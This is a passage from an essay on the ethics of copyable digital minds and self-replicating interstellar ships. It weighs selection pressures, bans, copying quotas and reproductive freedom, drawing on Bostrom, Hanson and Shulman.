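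Bostrom recognised in 2003 that speed matters more on a person-affecting view, because people alive now will die of old age unless new technology arrives in time. They have to balance that danger against the danger of a catastrophe. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes up this view again and compares developing superintelligent AI to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Bostrom's models suggest that existing people should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe. According to the mathematician Olle Häggström, some cases favour launching at once with a 95 per cent chance of doom. Häggström found the focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work had stressed the enormous numbers who might live later. When Bostrom posted the paper online, he said he had set that wider perspective aside for future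 work.

The comparison with surgery does not fit a population of copyable minds, because their condition is not fatal. If they do not age and can keep backups, they lose little by waiting 1,000 years for a safer replicator. The person-affecting case for haste is strongest for mortal people who hope that advanced technology will save them, and once it has saved them, the same view supports caution.

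### Which minds would multiply

The calculations so far treat the minds as interchangeable, but some would want to copy themselves more than others. Suppose that 1 per cent of a population copy themselves at 10 per cent a year and the rest do not copy at all. After t years the two groups are equal when

0.01 × 1.1^t = 0.99

which gives t = 48. After a century, 99.3 per cent of the population belongs to the copying group. Starting with fewer copiers makes surprisingly little difference. If only one mind in a million copies itself, its descendants equal everyone else after 145 years, and if one in a billion does, after 217.

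If minds that copy themselves pass the wish to copy on to their descendants, the society's character changes within a few human lifetimes, even if nobody attacks anyone and the copiers are no wiser or happier than the rest. If every copy gets a vote, elections change too.

The growth depends on a supply of new computers. In the example, the population reaches 139 times its original size after a century. If hardware were limited, the copiers could multiply only by taking other people's places. Shulman and Bostrom warn that economic pressure might lead to frequent erasure of "obsolete" minds, since a computer's owner could immediately replace its occupant with a newer mind that earned more. If each computer in a fixed stock of a billion got a new occupant every year, a billion minds would die annually. A ban that froze the hardware supply would therefore need a companion rule giving each mind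 secure possession of the machine it runs on.

Bostrom described a gloomier version of this selection in a 2004 essay, "The Future of Human Evolution". He imagined uploaded minds that give up play, art and friendship because more single-minded competitors outbreed them. Some might hand over so much of their thinking to specialised software that nobody conscious remained. He argued that only a singleton, a world order with one highest authority, could reliably steer evolution away from such an outcome.

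At the edge of an expanding civilisation, the pressure could be much stronger. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a wave of colonists who land at a star, build up resources and send out more ships. Let N be the number of ships that a colony launches, and A the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. Then

surviving offspring per colony = N / A

If colonies at the leading edge had more than one surviving offspring on average, some colonists could leave a little earlier or fly a little further, have fewer surviving offspring as a result, and still grow in number while pulling ahead. Their descendants would become the new leading edge. The process stops only when no such improvement is left, at which point each colony there has exactly one surviving offspring on average.

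For robot ships, this would merely be wasteful. If Wiley's computerised settlers were on board, a colony that launched a million ships would expect to lose all but one, along with everyone who had no backup elsewhere. The colonists who stayed at the front would be those willing to accept such losses. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks behind. The colonists would take whatever supports quick growth and move on, and any who fell behind would try to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations.

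Hanson's result holds only if the colonists vary in what they want, each colony is free to act on its own wishes, and whoever reaches an empty star first can keep it. Selection must also have had enough time to take effect. Hanson's paper leaves coordination between colonies for later research, and in Hanson (2008), an essay on the same frontier, he made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

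Fewer generations would also weaken the effect. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, observes that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so selection has many generations to act on. Ships that flew directly to distant targets would need few generations, so their passengers' values would have fewer chances to drift and selection would have much less variation to act on.

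Decent colonists might also be able to keep up with ruthless ones. Shulman, on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), compared two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts care only about expanding quickly. Shulman concluded that spreading happiness to the stars would be little harder than just spreading, because the Eudaimonians can put nearly everything into expansion at first and start the good lives once they have secured the territory. Stars burn for billions of years, so a short delay loses them very little.

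If that is right, a ban is itself risky, because it leaves every star empty for whoever breaks it first, when careful minds could have expanded early and occupied those stars. Bostrom and Shulman expect rapidly growing populations of digital minds to make unclaimed space resources far more important, and warn that a society with access to them could soon dwarf one without. A ban protects against selection only as long as it holds everywhere. If people expect it to fail eventually, they have some reason to let cautious settlers go first.

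### Reproductive freedom

Many people regard having children as a basic freedom and would object to a government deciding who could have them. Copyable minds could fairly make the same objection to a ban. The ban might seem worse if biological citizens had written it, since they would gain safety while software citizens gave up most of the descendants.

Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same abilities and the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of. A rule that restricted software people simply for being software would violate this principle. But the principle allows different rules where the practical situation differs, and they give the ease of copying as an example. They compare limits on reproduction with campaign finance laws, which may restrict how a billionaire uses a right that everyone has.

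Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes. Some would have enormous numbers of children they could not support, and the cost would soon bankrupt any welfare system. Human societies would surely restrict how quickly people could reproduce. If that limit would be fair to humans, a similar one can be fair to software minds who can reproduce as fast.

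This is a good argument against unlimited copying, but it does not show that a ban on replicators is fair. The harms in the garden-debris case are poverty, neglect and swamped elections. A society can prevent these without giving up replicators, and a ban would not prevent them at home, where ordinary factories could still make computers.

The better defence of a ban is that everyone shares the risk. A right to have children does not normally include a right to expose everyone else to a chance of death, and a runaway replicator could kill people who had no part in building it and gained nothing from it. If one copy in ten trillion goes wrong, the risk from a single family's settlement ship is negligible. But a galaxy of settlers would launch 10^11 such ships, and societies often restrict acts that are dangerous only in large numbers.

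Shared risk justifies only as much restriction as the risk requires. It cannot justify forbidding people to copy a mind onto a spare computer, because that creates no new replicator. The argument applies most strongly to leaving in a ship that can build more ships. Forbidding that would be a serious loss of freedom, because people who dislike their government, or fear that it is becoming a tyranny, would have nowhere to go beyond its supply lines.

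Expansion would only briefly remove the need to limit copying. A population of ten billion minds that grew by 10 per cent a year would reach 10^25, the number Bostrom estimates one star could support, after about 360 years. Ships could not reach other stars fast enough to keep up with such growth, so a society of copyable minds would have to slow down within a few centuries, with or without replicators. A ban would determine where the limit fell, so the society would lose only the chance to spread out.

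### Quotas and ships built at home

Shulman and Bostrom suggest several gentler rules. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs, or obtain a permit from a fixed quota. A mind that copied itself might have to share its one vote among all the copies, which would remove the political reward for copying.

A quota with tradable permits would protect the hardware supply but do little to preserve the mix of minds. Take the earlier population, in which 1 per cent of minds want to copy themselves at 10 per cent a year, and suppose that a quota limits total growth to 1 per cent a year. Without the quota, the copiers would equal everyone else in number after about 48 years. If they can buy the permits that others do not want, they take about 84 years. If each mind can use only its own share and cannot sell it, they take about 460 years.

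Designers could also create new minds with no wish to copy themselves. Shulman and Bostrom consider a related idea, in which new digital minds would reliably support the rights of existing humans, and ask whether it is objectionable to engineer someone's preferences to secure their consent. Parents already try to pass on their values, but their children can argue with them. A ban would be very stable if its subjects could not want to repeal it, but nobody would be left to object if it turned out to be a mistake.

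The main alternative for those who want to leave is a ship that cannot replicate. At the local density of stars, the nearest thousand lie within about 39 light years. A civilisation that launched one ship a day could launch a computer to each of them in less than three years. At a tenth of the speed of light, the last would arrive within four centuries. The settlers could then follow as radio or laser signals, taking at most about 39 years. Bostrom and Shulman think moving a mind from one computer to another in this way can count as survival.

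In the earlier comparison, expansion with replicators gave a population of 1,000 units at a risk of 1 per cent a century. If each of these thousand settlements held one unit and the risk stayed at the ban's 0.01 per cent, the expected total would be ten million unit-centuries, 100 times as much as with replicators. The settlements would need spare parts from home. One shipment to each per century would require ten launches a year, which is modest for a civilisation able to settle the stars.

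Keeping the risk that low would be difficult. A thousand settlements would each have the skill and some of the machinery to finish building a replicator. If each had a one in 100,000 chance per century of starting a disaster that destroyed all the others, the total risk would be back at 1 per cent per century. The home system could respond to a violation by withholding parts, as the owner of a lunar factory could. But a settlement that had built a replicator would no longer need the parts, while one that had not would face losing its life support.

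Cutting off the supply of chips would only stop robots, but it would kill software people when their computers wore out, unless they could transmit themselves somewhere else first. A civilisation that relied on this safeguard would have a duty to keep enough spare computers at home for every settler it had sent out to return.
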